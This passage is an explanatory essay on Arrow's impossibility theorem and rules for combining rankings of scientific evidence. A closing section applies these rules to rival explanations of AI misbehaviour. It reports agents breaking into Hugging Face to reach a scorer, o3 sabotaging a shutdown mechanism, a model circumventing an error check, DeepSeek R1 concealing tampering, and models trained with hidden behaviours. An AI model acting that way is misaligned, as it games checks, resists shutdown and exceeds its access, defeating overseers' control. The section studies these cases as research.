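Okasha objects that Arrow's conditions can also contradict each other on a smaller domain. Economists have known since the late 1970s that many restricted domains lead to the same impossibility. So Morreau needed to show that some rule meets the other conditions when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary. Okasha did not know whether such a rule existed.

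John Weymark, following a suggestion by Wulf Gaertner, gave Okasha an example of such a rule for the case in which neither criterion ties any theories. Nguyen (2019) points out in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* that Sakai and Shimoji had already settled the general question in 2006, showing that suitable rules exist whenever there are at least three theories and the fixed criterion does not tie them all.

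One such rule puts the simplest theory first and ranks the rest by accuracy. It always produces a ranking, and it ranks one theory above another if it is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C. Independence holds because A always comes first and the order of B and C depends only on which is more accurate. Neither criterion is a dictator, because C can rank above B despite being less simple, and A ranks above B and C even when they are more accurate.

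The rule meets the conditions, but only by letting a single criterion decide each pair. Independence makes this hard to avoid. A is always simpler than B, so their overall order can depend only on which is more accurate. If A is more accurate, unanimity requires the rule to rank A above B. If B is more accurate, the rule must always rank A higher, so that simplicity decides the pair, always rank B higher, so that accuracy decides it, or always declare a tie.

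Most ways of assigning pairs to criteria lead to cycles. Suppose simplicity decides between A and B, while accuracy decides the other two pairs. If accuracy ranks B first, C second and A last, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When accuracy never ties theories, checking every combination leaves only four rules without a dictator:

| A against B | B against C | A against C | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
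| Simplicity decides | Accuracy decides | Simplicity decides | A is always first |
| Simplicity decides | Tie if the criteria disagree | Simplicity decides | A is always first |
| Accuracy decides | Simplicity decides | Simplicity decides | C is always last |
| Tie if the criteria disagree | Simplicity decides | Simplicity decides | C is always last |

Simplicity decides at least two of the three pairs under each of these rules. Nguyen proves a related result for any number of criteria, one of which is fixed. Among any three theories, either the fixed criterion decides at least one pair, or one of the other criteria decides all three. With enough theories, every criterion can decide at least one pair. For example, a rule for five theories could put the simplest first, rank the next two by accuracy, and the two most complex by scope.

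These rules avoid the impossibility, but it is hard to imagine a scientist using them. Under the first rule in the table, A would stay first even if experiments had refuted it and B fitted every observation. The rule also doesn't suit Morreau's own view that scientists must balance accuracy against simplicity to avoid fitting the noise in their data. It never balances the two, and it compares B with C by accuracy alone.

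### Why treating theories alike brings the problem back

The rule that puts the simplest theory first also treats similar pairs differently. Suppose A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C, but B is more accurate than A, and C is more accurate than B. The rule ranks A above B, favouring the simpler theory, but ranks C above B, favouring the more accurate one.

A condition called neutrality forbids this. If the criteria order one pair of theories the same way as another pair, in the same profile or a different one, the rule must also order both pairs the same way. Neutrality is stronger than independence, which requires this only for the same two theories in different profiles. Morreau allows that ecologists and physicists may weigh simplicity differently, but he expects choices within one field to follow the same principles.

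He then proves that a result like Arrow's holds again if the rule is neutral and the domain is rich. A domain is rich if every way the criteria could rank three theories occurs in some profile in the domain, though not necessarily for the same three theories each time. No rule with a rich domain and finitely many criteria satisfies all three of neutrality, unanimity and non-dictatorship.

Morreau's example has twelve theories in four groups of three. In the simplicity ranking, one group is tied throughout, one has two theories tied for first place, one has two tied for last, and one has no ties. For each group, thirteen bodies of data produce all thirteen possible rankings of its theories by fit. The domain therefore has only 52 profiles, all with the same simplicity ranking, but every pattern of simplicity and fit rankings for three theories occurs in one of the groups.

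Morreau adapts Geanakoplos's proof. Where Geanakoplos moves an option up or down a ranking, Morreau uses other theories that are already in the required order, and neutrality ensures that the same verdict applies. So fixing the simplicity ranking is not enough by itself to exempt a rule that treats all theories alike from the impossibility result. Morreau leaves open whether the theories in any real science are varied enough to form a rich domain.

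### Evidence could have come out differently

Simplicity has no obvious counterpart among methods of gathering evidence. In an experiment on ferrets, more animals or different ones might have fallen ill, and the results might then have favoured another route of transmission. Okasha makes the same point about his Bayesian example. The data could have given the theories different likelihoods, and a scientist could have started with different priors, so neither the ranking by likelihood nor the ranking by prior is rigid.

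The limit on fit also matters less here, because it arises when one theory implies another. The hypotheses that researchers compare when combining evidence usually exclude each other, as when they ask which route accounts for most infections.

Stegenga calls the unrestricted domain "nearly a dictate of reason". If a rule accepted only some combinations of rankings, scientists might one day have evidence that it could not combine. He adds that it is hard to think of a reason to restrict the domain other than to avoid the theorem.

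This defence is persuasive for a rule that a panel chooses before it has any results. A panel that already has some results might try to treat them as fixed. Suppose the ranking from outbreak patterns is already known, with contact first, droplet second and airborne last, but the animal experiments are still running. The panel could put contact first and rank the other two by the animal experiments. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions on the profiles that remain possible.

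But the panel would presumably have chosen differently if outbreak patterns had favoured the airborne route. The economist Serge Kolm argued that justifying a choice requires asking what the same procedure would have chosen if people's preferences had been different. The panel's procedure might be to put first whichever hypothesis outbreak patterns favour most, and rank the others by the animal experiments. That procedure violates independence. Suppose outbreak patterns rank contact above droplet, while animal experiments rank droplet above contact. With those rankings fixed, the procedure puts contact above droplet if outbreak patterns favour contact most, but reverses the order if they favour airborne most.

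Lehtinen argues that the theorem matters only when the actual rankings produce a cycle, which researchers can check by looking at the rankings. If majority comparisons produce a ranking, a panel can adopt it without considering profiles that did not occur. The panel still needs another plan for cases in which the comparisons produce a cycle.

### Hypotheses that lie on a line

Some questions restrict the rankings that evidence is likely to produce, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Suppose researchers want to know what share of influenza infections is airborne, and their hypotheses are 20%, 50% and 80%. Evidence that points to 20% will usually support 50% better than 80%, because 50% is closer.

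Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, give the general definition. When the options lie on a line, a ranking is single-peaked if it has a favourite option, the peak, and options become worse as they move away from it on either side. If the peak is $\beta$, then

$$\beta \le x < y \ \ \text{or} \ \ \beta \ge x > y \quad \Longrightarrow \quad x \succ_i y$$

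A single-peaked ranking can place two options on opposite sides of its peak in either order. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if every ranking is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons form a ranking.

Likelihoods often have this shape when several methods estimate the same quantity. The next table uses invented data in which each of three methods classifies ten infections as airborne or not. Under each hypothesis, each infection has an independent chance of being airborne.

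| Method | Airborne infections | Likelihood of 20% | Likelihood of 50% | Likelihood of 80% | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak tracing | 2 of 10 | 0.302 | 0.044 | 0.00007 | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| Household study | 6 of 10 | 0.006 | 0.205 | 0.088 | 50%, 80%, 20% |
| Hospital study | 9 of 10 | 0.000004 | 0.010 | 0.268 | 80%, 50%, 20% |

The 50% hypothesis beats each of the others by two methods to one, and 80% beats 20% by the same margin, so the results form a ranking. No other results from such studies could have produced a cycle either. With three methods, a cycle requires each hypothesis to come last on one of them, and the 50% hypothesis can never come last because it lies between the other two.

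The argument extends to more hypotheses and any odd number of methods. For simplicity, we assume there are no ties. If we list the methods' favourite hypotheses in order along the line, the middle one, $M$, beats every other hypothesis by a majority. More than half of the methods have their favourites at $M$ or to its right, and all of these rank $M$ above everything to its left. By the same reasoning, more than half rank $M$ above everything to its right. Removing $M$ leaves rankings that are still single-peaked, so the same argument identifies second place, and so on down the list.

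Majority rule therefore meets all of Arrow's other conditions on this domain. The restriction comes from the question and the statistical model, so there is an independent reason for it, which Stegenga doubted was possible.

But cycles can still occur when the hypotheses lie on a line. Suppose a method shows that two patients caught the virus by the same kind of route, airborne or not, but cannot show which. If a share $s$ of infections is airborne and the two cases are independent, this result has probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$. That is 0.68 for both 20% and 80%, but 0.50 for 50%, so the likelihood has two peaks. If the method also gave slight evidence for 80%, it would rank 80% first, 20% second and 50% last. Replacing the hospital study with this method would produce a cycle.

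The influenza cycle in the earlier sections has the same cause. If we arrange the routes by how far the virus travels, droplet lies between contact and airborne, but the mathematical models rank it last.

An even number of methods causes a different problem. With only outbreak tracing and the household study, 20% ties with both 50% and 80%, but 50% beats 80% by two to nothing. These results do not form a ranking, even though they contain no cycle of wins, because two hypotheses that both tie with 20% should tie with each other. Le Breton and Weymark describe a solution that adds the fixed rankings of imaginary "phantom voters", one fewer than the number of real voters. This makes the total odd, and the real voters outnumber the phantoms, so the rule respects unanimity.

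With two methods, the panel would add one phantom. If the phantom's ranking is 20%, 50%, 80%, then 20% wins, and if its ranking is the reverse, 50% wins. So a phantom works much like a prior opinion, and the panel would have to justify its choice of phantom.

Majority rule still ignores the strength of the evidence. It would put 50% first even if the hospital study had found 90 airborne infections out of 100 instead of 9 out of 10.

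### Hypotheses and their auxiliary assumptions

A method rarely tests a hypothesis in isolation. An experiment on ferrets is relevant to human influenza only if ferrets catch the virus in much the same way as people. The physicist Pierre Duhem emphasised that scientists test a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions like this one, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false. Confirmational holism is the view that evidence supports or undermines the whole combination.

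In *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice*, Cresto and Tajer (2020) argue that holism restricts the profiles that a reasonable rule has to accept. They therefore give up unrestricted domain, and conclude that in typical examples Arrow's result does not apply to combining evidence. On their account, Duhem's problem, which normally looks like an obstacle to testing hypotheses, makes it possible to combine evidence when there are at least three options.

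An invented example shows how auxiliary assumptions can rule out profiles. Suppose a panel ranks four combinations, each pairing a route of transmission among people (contact or airborne) with an assumption about whether ferrets resemble people in this respect. If ferrets do not resemble people, the route among people makes no difference to what we should expect to observe in ferrets. The ferret experiment must therefore rank "contact, and ferrets are different" and "airborne, and ferrets are different" equally, whatever its results. Profiles in which it ranks one above the other cannot occur, for a reason independent of Arrow's theorem.

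Whether such restrictions are strong enough to avoid the theorem depends on the case. If there are three combinations that every method could still rank in any order, however the other methods ranked them, then the independence condition would let us ignore the rest. The theorem would apply to those three, and one method would be a dictator over them.

A ranking of combinations may also fail to answer the original question. Suppose the overall ranking puts "airborne, and ferrets are similar" first, "airborne, and ferrets are different" last, and the two contact combinations in between. A hospital wants to know whether the virus is airborne, but the airborne hypothesis is part of both the best and the worst combination. To compare the two routes, the panel would need to know how probable it is that ferrets resemble people and how strongly the evidence supports each combination.

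## Rules that combine rankings by giving up a condition

If methods supply only rankings, and any combination of rankings might occur, a panel that wants no dictator has to give up ordered output, unanimity or independence. The best-known rules give up either ordered output or independence. A profile with nine methods shows how much the rules' verdicts can differ. Four methods rank the hypotheses A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

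| Rule | Verdict on this profile | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A above B, B above C, C above A | Ordered output |
| Unanimity rule | No pair ranked | Ordered output |
| Borda count | A and B tied, C last | Independence |
| Kemeny's rule | A, B, C | Independence |

### Majority rule

A beats B by six methods to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. As in the influenza cycle, a panel that compares the hypotheses two at a time can end up with any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first.

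According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow came to defend transitivity by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. The argument seems at least as good for evidence as for elections, because the order in which a panel reads its reports does not affect what the reports support.

The panel could instead declare all the hypotheses in a cycle tied. This restores a ranking but gives up independence, since A's lead of six to three over B would place A above B only if C's position did not complete a cycle. With four hypotheses, the rule can violate unanimity too. Suppose three methods rank the hypotheses A, B, C, D, then B, C, D, A, and then C, D, A, B. The majorities favour A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, so the panel would declare a four-way tie, although every method ranks C above D.

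### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule ranks one hypothesis above another only if every method does, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. It never produces a cycle, but it wastes much of the evidence. Suppose nine independent methods each have an 80% chance of ranking a pair correctly. A majority will be right 98% of the time, but all nine will rank the pair correctly only 13% of the time. Adding a method can reduce the number of pairs the rule ranks but never increase it, so the rule becomes less informative as evidence accumulates.

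Other rules that leave pairs unranked face a similar problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dropped the requirement that ties be transitive, so that A can rank above B even though both tie with C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that every rule meeting Arrow's other conditions then creates an oligarchy, a group whose members decide any question on which they all agree and can each veto any verdict against their own strict preference.

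Gibbard's result also covers transitive partial rankings, because a panel can relabel each unranked pair as a tie. If the panel treats all methods alike, every method must belong to the oligarchy, so if one method ranks a pair in the opposite order from all the others, the panel cannot adopt the others' order.

A panel can avoid the vetoes by giving up more of transitivity. For example, it can rank one hypothesis above another only if more than two thirds of the methods do. Three hypotheses can't then form a cycle, because each method agrees with at most two of a cycle's three steps. In the nine-method profile, only B's lead over C meets this threshold, so the panel can reject C and keep A and B.

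This rule has drawbacks too. If seven of nine methods rank A above B and seven rank B above C, as few as five may rank A above C, and the panel would then leave A and C unranked relative to each other. The threshold also has to rise with the number of hypotheses, to three quarters for four and four fifths for five, so it gets closer to unanimity.

### Is a set of acceptable hypotheses enough?

Some philosophers doubt that a complete ranking is necessary. In *Constraints on rational theory choice* (2017), Bradley replies to Okasha that rationality requires scientists only to rule out certain theories, not to rank them all. Bradley's earlier preprint, *Rational theory choice* (2013), adds that further assumptions about which theories are possible can make rationality more demanding.

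A simple version for evidence would reject a hypothesis if every method ranks the same rival above it. In the example with four hypotheses, the panel would reject D and keep A, B and C. In the nine-method profile, the rule would keep all three hypotheses.

Whether this is enough depends on what the panel needs. If the droplet and airborne hypotheses both remain, a hospital can give its staff respirators that protect against both. If the remaining hypotheses call for different precautions and the hospital can afford only one, it still needs a way to choose.

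Okasha notes that scientists can apparently judge which of several theories is best overall, and often seem rational when they do. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* offers an explanation that requires very little of a combination rule. Sometimes one theory is better than its rivals by every criterion, so scientists choose it however they weigh the criteria. The paper's examples include Newton's physics against Descartes's and Darwin's theory against creationism.

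The example of Newton seems too simple. Huygens and Leibniz objected that gravity acting across empty space made no mechanical sense, so Descartes's physics arguably did better on consistency with accepted ideas. Agreement on every criterion may therefore be rarer than the paper suggests, and agreement among many fallible methods is rarer still. Bradley's weaker standard avoids the theorem, but it will often leave a panel with several acceptable hypotheses if the panel uses only rankings.

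### The Borda count

The Borda count gives A and B 10 points each and C 7, although six of the nine methods rank A above B. The other three rank B first, C second and A third, so each gives B two points more than A. Those six points cancel the one-point leads that A gets from the other six methods.

The Borda count gives up independence even when there is no cycle, as in the earlier reversal with five methods. Voting theorists often defend independence on the grounds that rules without it are easy to manipulate. For example, if one of the methods that ranked the hypotheses A, B, C had ranked them A, C, B instead, B would have had 9 points and A would have won outright. With evidence, the risk is that the people who turn an experiment's results into a ranking will manipulate it, especially if the results leave them room for judgement.

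### Kemeny's rule

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group should choose the ranking that disagrees least with its members' rankings. If we consider only rankings without ties, this is the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons. Each of the nine methods orders three pairs, so there are 27 comparisons in all.

| Ranking | Agreements |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 + 7 + 4 = 17 |
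| B, C, A | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 |
| B, A, C | 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 |
| C, A, B | 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 |
| A, C, B | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| C, B, A | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |

Kemeny's rule therefore returns A, B, C. With three hypotheses, it breaks a cycle by reversing the narrowest majority, which here is C's five-to-four lead over A. If the majorities form a ranking without ties, the rule returns that ranking because it has the most agreements.

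The rule gives up independence when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose all nine methods moved B to last place without changing how they order A and C. The majorities would then form the ranking C, A, B. In the original profile, the rule ranks A above C, although the same five methods rank C above A.

Dropping the last hypothesis from Kemeny's ranking never changes the order of the others, because a hypothesis in last place contributes the same number of agreements however the others are arranged. The same is true of the first hypothesis. If the panel later drops C, A stays above B, and if it drops A, B stays above C. But if it drops B, C moves above A. Under the Borda count, dropping the first or last hypothesis can change the order of the others, as the earlier example with five methods showed.

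### Rankings as noisy reports

Condorcet had suggested another way to choose a ranking, which Peyton Young reconstructed in 1988. It assumes there is a correct order of the hypotheses, which each method detects imperfectly. The panel should choose the order that makes the observed rankings most probable.

Suppose each method has the same probability $p$, greater than 1/2, of ordering any given pair correctly, and that all these errors are independent. A method that judged three pairs separately could produce a cycle, with probability $p(1-p)$. Since every method in fact produces a ranking, we exclude those cases and divide by the probability of what remains. If an order agrees with $m$ of the 27 comparisons, the probability of the nine rankings given that order is:

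$$\frac{p^{m}(1-p)^{27-m}}{\big(1-p(1-p)\big)^{9}}$$

The denominator is the same for every order, so the observed rankings are most probable under the order with the most agreements, which is Kemeny's. For two orders whose agreements differ by $d$, the likelihood ratio is $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{d}$. If the methods order each pair correctly 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio of A, B, C to B, C, A is only $1.5^2 = 2.25$. If all six orders were equally probable beforehand, A, B, C has a probability of 47% given the profile, so it is the best guess but is probably wrong.

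This argument also explains why a third hypothesis might matter when comparing two others. If many methods rank B above C and many rank C above A, those rankings are indirect evidence that B belongs above A, because the correct order is transitive. Under the independence condition, the panel cannot use this evidence.

The most probable order can begin with a hypothesis that is not the most likely to come first. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, and each method has a 55% chance of ordering any given pair correctly. The most probable order is A, B, C, at 29%. But adding the probabilities of the two orders that begin with each hypothesis gives B a 44% chance of coming first and A 40%. B also has the highest Borda score, as the hypothesis most likely to come first always does when methods are only slightly better than coin tosses. Kemeny's rule, which picks the most probable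 order, may therefore be the wrong choice for a panel that needs only the best hypothesis.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the methods are equally reliable. If the two methods that rank C, A, B order pairs correctly 90% of the time and the other seven only 60%, each of the two should count more than five times as much as each of the seven, because a method's weight is proportional to $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p is the probability that it orders a pair correctly. The most probable order is then C, A, B.

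The result depends on the assumption that the methods err independently. If the four methods that rank the hypotheses A, B, C all rely on the same data and always make the same mistakes, they should count as one, and B, C, A becomes the most probable order. The model also assumes that every pair is equally easy to judge, which is unlikely if two hypotheses make almost the same predictions and the third makes different ones.

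A deeper difficulty is that there may be no correct order to detect. Hypotheses about what share of infections is airborne can be ranked by how close they are to the true share. But if one of three hypotheses is true and the other two are simply false, no fact determines which false one should rank second.

In that case, the panel should ask how often methods put the true hypothesis in each place. Suppose they put it first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7, and order the two false hypotheses at random. Each Borda point then doubles a hypothesis's likelihood, so the Borda count correctly ranks A and B as equally well supported, and each has eight times the likelihood of C. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same rankings favour B over A by 3.2 to 1. The case for a particular rule depends on these error rates, which a panel with only rankings does not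 have.

### How often do majorities form a cycle?

Three methods can rank three hypotheses without ties in $6^3 = 216$ ways. A cycle can run in either of two directions, and for each direction there are six ways to assign the three rankings that produce it to the methods. So 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) produce a cycle.

If methods rank hypotheses at random, the chance that no hypothesis beats all the others rises to about 7.8% for nine methods and approaches 8.8% as the number of methods grows. The number of hypotheses matters more. With three methods, the chance is 11% for four hypotheses and 16% for five.

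But useful methods do not rank hypotheses at random. On the model of noisy reports, the chance that three methods produce a cycle over three hypotheses is:

$$\frac{6\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^4}{\big(1-p(1-p)\big)^3}$$

The chance of a cycle is 5.6% when $p$ is 0.5, 2.4% when $p$ is 0.7, and 0.7% when $p$ is 0.8. Cycles should therefore be rare among independent methods that are fairly reliable. They could be much more common if the methods are biased in different directions, because repeating the studies would then reproduce the same conflict.

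The rarity of majority cycles counts in favour of Kemeny's rule. If the majorities form a ranking without ties, Kemeny's rule gives the panel the same result as majority rule, and the panel gives up independence only to deal with cycles. The Borda count can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle.

### Going back for more evidence

Lehtinen pointed out that researchers can also break a cycle by adding methods or re-examining old ones. In the nine-method profile, adding two methods with the ranking A, B, C would put A first, adding four with the ranking B, C, A would put B first, and adding six with the ranking C, A, B would put C first.

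Adding studies is often the best response, but the panel has to guard against choosing the result. Researchers may be able to guess which answer a new animal experiment or model will support, and a panel that keeps adding methods until it likes the result could reach any of the three answers. It should decide in advance which studies to add and count all of them, including any that bring the cycle back.

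Re-examining old studies carries the same risk. If researchers found a mistake in one of the B, C, A methods and corrected its ranking to B, A, C, the majorities would form the ranking A, B, C. A panel that looked for mistakes only in the five methods that favour C over A would therefore tend to choose A, whichever hypothesis was true. It should check the other four just as carefully.

New evidence can also take a long time to arrive. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* gives the example of Copernicus's theory, which helped astronomers with their calculations but conflicted with the accepted physics of a stationary Earth. Newton resolved the conflict 144 years after Copernicus published. A hospital in an epidemic cannot wait that long, so it needs a rule to use in the meantime.

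On a second look, the panel may also find that the methods address different questions. Lehtinen lists this among the real problems of combining evidence. Some influenza studies might concern households, for instance, and others hospital wards or aircraft. If influenza spreads mainly by contact in homes but mainly through the air in aircraft, the rankings could conflict even though every study was correct. The panel should then give a separate verdict for each setting, which may remove the cycle without new evidence.

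## Rankings of goal hypotheses about AI systems

When an AI system does something its developer did not intend, investigators may have several rival explanations of what it was trying to do, and different tests may rank them differently. Each explanation is a goal hypothesis, a claim about what the system's behaviour is directed at.

Suppose a coding assistant repairs a program and writes a clear report, which a person reads. Automatic checks score the repair, and it passes them all. The assistant's goal might be to do the task, to get a high score, or to win the reader's approval. As long as good work scores well and pleases the reader, all three hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ if one of the checks is faulty. An assistant that aims to do the task would point out the fault, one that aims for a high score might exploit it, and one that aims for approval might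 do whatever the reader seemed likely to praise.

AI systems may not have goals in any strict sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating misaligned behaviour, treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain what a model does in many situations. The essay concedes that even this may assume too much coherence, because one part of a model might produce an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. Some evidence also suggests that models' misbehaviour is not strongly aimed at results. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that the effectiveness of an unsanctioned action made little difference to how often models took it. But the paper warns that its scenarios varied effectiveness more subtly than other features, and that the models may not have understood the change.

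### Tests that could rank them

The most direct test of a hypothesis is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In one case from the essay, investigators asked the language model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic error check to a software library. The library already contained many errors, which had to be fixed before the change could go through. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the check instead. It might have been avoiding effort, or it might have misunderstood the task. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became steadily rarer, as they would if the model were avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task, it would be expected to say sometimes that the errors should stay, but it never did when the investigators asked about the same situation in the third person.

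Investigators can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before acting, or ask it about its goals, but one answer is not enough. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models with narrow extra training about their goals and got contradictory answers. One answer openly stated an aim to gain control. Another denied having hidden goals and then described a secret "Omega Protocol" that sometimes put keeping users engaged above accuracy. A model may also not admit to its behaviour when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that do this, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty.

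A third source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. In principle they could reveal a goal that the model does not state, but so far they seem to add little. Anthropic gave AI investigators tools for reading activations and had them predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. These investigators did no better than those that only read the transcript.

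When experimenters implant a behaviour in a model, they know which hypothesis about it is true. They can count how often a test ranks that hypothesis first, which gives them the error rates that a panel with only rankings lacks. Those rates may not apply to goals that arise by accident in ordinary training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misbehaving models use ambiguous concepts and too few causal experiments, and so read too much into what the models do.

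### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, describe a case in which different tests ranked a model's motives differently. They told Kimi K2.5 to improve an email asking investors to fund a technology company. One of the files revealed that the company's main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to track an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the investigators replaced the surveillance material with something harmless.

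The model might have acted out of ethical concern about the surveillance, worry about the law, or a wish to protect the investors. Three of the tests can form a profile.

| Test | Ethics | Law | Investors | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings for which the model gave this reason | 84% | 97% | 100% | Investors, law, ethics |
| Rate of warnings after an edit aimed at this motive (65% before) | 35% | 56% | 54% | Ethics, investors, law |
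| Place when the model had to rank its motives | First | Second | Fourth | Ethics, law, investors |

Singh and colleagues conclude that ethical concern was the main driver and that the other two motives contributed. Majority rule also ranks ethics first, because it beats each of the others by two tests to one. Investors beats law by the same margin. But if the model had put law above ethics when it ranked its motives, the result would have been a cycle in which ethics beats investors, investors beats law, and law beats ethics. Second place is also insecure, because it depends on a difference of two percentage points between the effects of two edits.

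A further test favours the investor hypothesis instead. The investigators kept the surveillance material but changed the recipient of the email. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, new investors in 65%, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. If the model were acting purely from ethical concern, these rates should not have varied so much. A wish to protect people with money at stake explains them fairly well. If this test counts as a fourth method, the ethics and investor hypotheses have two tests each in their favour. If it counts as part of the second method, since both change the situation, someone has to merge the two sets of results first, which is the same problem as with the ferrets and guinea pigs. The two tests that rely on the model's own account of itself might likewise count as one method with inconsistent results.

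The edits are also hard to compare. The investigators weakened the ethical motive by replacing surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, the legal motive by adding a statement that the operations were lawful, and the investor motive by stating that the investment carried no risk. The ethical edit may have had the largest effect partly because it was the most drastic. In a second scenario, about moving people to make way for infrastructure, a general assurance of legality cut warnings from 62% to 33%, nearly as much as the ethical edit had in the first scenario.

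These hypotheses do not exclude one another, either. When the investigators removed several motives at once, warnings fell to about 3% of runs, so the model seems to have had more than one motive. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced warnings only from 65% to 59% of runs. After the investigators removed the other main motives, the same change reduced warnings from 19% to 3%. A panel could still rank claims about which motive has the largest effect, but the ranking may depend on what else is in the scenario.

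### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An automatic scorer marked the exercises, and many of the agents had an exercise that was impossible to solve. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

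An AI model read the agents' reasoning and tagged every motive it found. It tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another 66 tags were for a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, 44 for opportunistic exploration and 21 for helping other agents. The model judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

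The result depends heavily on the tagging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues say that they had no time to inspect the tags carefully, that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception by the tagging model. They also had no access to the model behind the other 95%, so they could not edit its instructions and run it again. The tags and the judgements of main motive count as one method, because the same model produced both from the same transcripts.

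Even so, this evidence separates doing the task from seeking a passing score better than most evidence does. The instructions allowed only one way of completing each exercise, and agents often wrote that they were departing from it. It is less clear how much helping other agents mattered. Few agents were tagged with this motive, but many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own exercise, and some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail it. The motive therefore seems to rank higher by their conduct than by the tags. But some volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. One researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

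### Self-preservation, consistency and finishing the task

Different tests can also produce the same ranking. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's model o3, while working through a set of problems, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. o3 might have been trying to preserve itself or to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. Reading the reasoning and editing the instructions thus both ranked task completion above self-preservation as an explanation.

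That does not settle what o3 was doing, because a profile of one system is poor evidence about another. In the original experiments, telling the models to allow shutdown stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting but not three OpenAI models. Across more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that resistance varied widely between models and depended on how clearly the instruction was worded.

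Singh and colleagues found similar agreement about DeepSeek R1. During a test, the model read a note apparently written by an earlier copy of itself. The note said that the copy had made the questions easier to keep the military from using the model in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs. It might have done so because it objected to the weapons, or to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct.

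The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, although the reason for the tampering was the same. In other models, the same change at most halved the rate. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which is evidence against the explanation that it trusted a note from itself more. Making R1 rewrite any sentence that mentioned the earlier copy's identity reduced the original rate to 33.0%. Both results favour consistency over objection to weapons as the explanation, though the second shows that the rewritten sentences account for only part of the behaviour.

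### Arrow's theorem in AI evaluation

Researchers have applied Arrow's theorem to AI, but to rankings of things other than goal hypotheses. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats performance measures as voters and language models as the options. On a set of logic questions, the order from best to worst is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 for accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 for speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 for brevity, so the pairwise majorities form a cycle.

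Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of one benchmark. They searched many combinations of measures, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison produces one. Averaging the models' places avoids cycles but violates independence. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues escape the theorem by restricting the domain, since measures such as accuracy and speed have known trade-offs. The rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried.

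Other work concerns human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Developers usually train a second program, a reward model, to score each answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that these scores can represent people's preferences only if those contain no cycle, and that under mild assumptions a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, point out that the usual training method corresponds to the Borda count, and develop versions based on other voting rules, including Kemeny's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a rule that chooses between answers partly by chance.

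Mishra had already applied Arrow's theorem to human feedback in 2023, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results suggestive but not decisive for training on human feedback.

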